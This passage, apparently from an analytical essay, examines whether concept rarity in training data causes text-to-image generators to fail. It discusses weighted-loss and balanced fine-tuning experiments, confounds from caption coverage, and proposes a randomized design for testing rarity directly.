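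The first factor is the weight, which measures how badly the network estimates the noise without the caption, and the second is the ordinary loss. Without a caption, the network tends to predict common content, so its error tends to be larger where the image shows something rare. Each region has its own weight, so a submarine can count for more than the sea around it.

Both models trained from scratch for four passes through the data. A third model used the ordinary loss for three passes and the weighted loss for the last pass.

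| Benchmark | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss in the last pass | Weighted loss throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-Mis | 46.2% | 51.8% | 62.9% |
| Inert-CompBench | 44% | 46% | 57% |

Both benchmarks test pairs of concepts. An image passes if a vision-language model detects both concepts in it, in the right relation. Inert-CompBench pairs a common concept with one that is less than a hundredth as frequent and rarely appears alongside it. A late change to the loss helped very little on those pairs.

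The images and the network were the same, so the change in the loss caused the improvement. But the weight depends on prediction error, not rarity, so it is also high for anything that is hard to predict without a caption. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating rarity. The researchers fine-tuned the model on images of ten concepts, five of them rare. Weights based on how often each concept occurred raised the success rate from 33.3% to 49.3%, and weights based on prediction error raised it to 65.7%. Giving rare concepts more weight helped, but the larger gain from using prediction error may have come partly from something other than rarity.

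Another of the paper's experiments used a model trained without any pictures of pianos or submarines. The researchers fine-tuned it on pictures of each, but none showing both, and then prompted it for a picture containing both.

| Piano pictures | Submarine pictures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| 150 | 150 | 56% |

Having five times as many pictures barely helped, but removing 99% of the piano pictures nearly tripled the success rate. A second pair, volcanoes and twins, gave a similar result. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes a related effect during generation, in which the common form of an object displaces a rare attribute even when the generator can draw each part separately.

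The paper concludes that balance matters more than quantity. But each version trained for 20,000 steps, and submarines appeared in half the training examples from the balanced set, compared with one in 100 from the unbalanced set. Balanced training therefore included about 50 times as many submarine examples, counting repeats. Training longer on the unbalanced set, to match that number, would separate the effect of balance from the effect of more training on submarines. Each success rate comes from only 25 prompts, so 20% and 56% are five and 14 successes.

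All these tests measure whether a generator can combine two concepts. They don't show that the same loss would make Kandinsky draw a feeder on its own.

### Why rarity may not be the cause

Bohacek and colleagues found a link between rarity and larger gaps. Even if that link isn't an artefact of the SAE or of sampling, it doesn't show that rarity causes the gaps, because rare concepts differ from common ones in other ways. Captions may name them less often, they may take up less of the picture, and they may be rarer in the text encoder's training data.

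Suppose a generator fails on 10% of the concepts that captions usually name and 60% of those they seldom name, regardless of how many training images show each concept. Suppose also that captions usually name 80% of common concepts but only 20% of rare ones. The generator will then fail on 20% of common concepts and 50% of rare ones. This difference comes entirely from the captions, so adding more images with the same poor captions would not reduce the failures.

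Verma and colleagues found several such complications when they compared how often people appear in LAION with how well Stable Diffusion imitates their faces. On average, a person or art style was present in only 60% of the images whose captions named it. Stable Diffusion imitated Thandiwe Newton surprisingly well given only 172 images under that name, because LAION had over 12,000 under the earlier spelling "Thandie". It imitated Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 images, well above the estimated threshold of 364. Other people were present in all but six of those images.

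The controlled experiments with coloured shapes showed that making a concept rarer in the training data can make a small generator fail, so rarity is a plausible cause. Testing whether it causes gaps in a large generator requires changing only the number of images of the concept. Ideally, according to Verma and colleagues, researchers would start from a dataset without the concept, add different numbers of its images, and train a new generator each time. They estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one concept with 100,000 available images.

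Varying many concepts at once would require training fewer generators. An experiment could use 60 concepts and four versions of the dataset, with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of each concept. Each concept would be randomly assigned a different count in each version, so that it gets each count once. Training one generator on each version would then be enough to compare every concept with itself at all four counts. Each version would have 15 concepts at each count, so a generator that turned out worse overall would affect all four counts equally. A model the size of the one in *Imbalance in Balance* would be sufficient.

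The researchers should identify a concept's images by looking at the pictures, because captions miss some and wrongly include others. They should replace any images they remove with unrelated ones, so the total stays the same, and train every version of the generator for the same number of steps. People should then judge the generated pictures of each concept without knowing how many training images it had.

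If the generator succeeds more often as the number of images of the same concept rises, scarcity is a cause, but if its success rate stays flat, something else produced the correlation. Repeating the four runs with captions that always name the concept would show how much of the problem comes from the captions. Training on 100 images, each used 100 times as often, would show whether the generator needs more varied images or only more repeated exposure to the same ones.

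Some developers already control how often each concept appears in their training data. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained with a quota of images for each concept, instead of following the concept's frequency on the web. A developer that uses quotas could run a smaller version of this experiment at almost no extra cost by randomising them for a few dozen concepts in its next training run.
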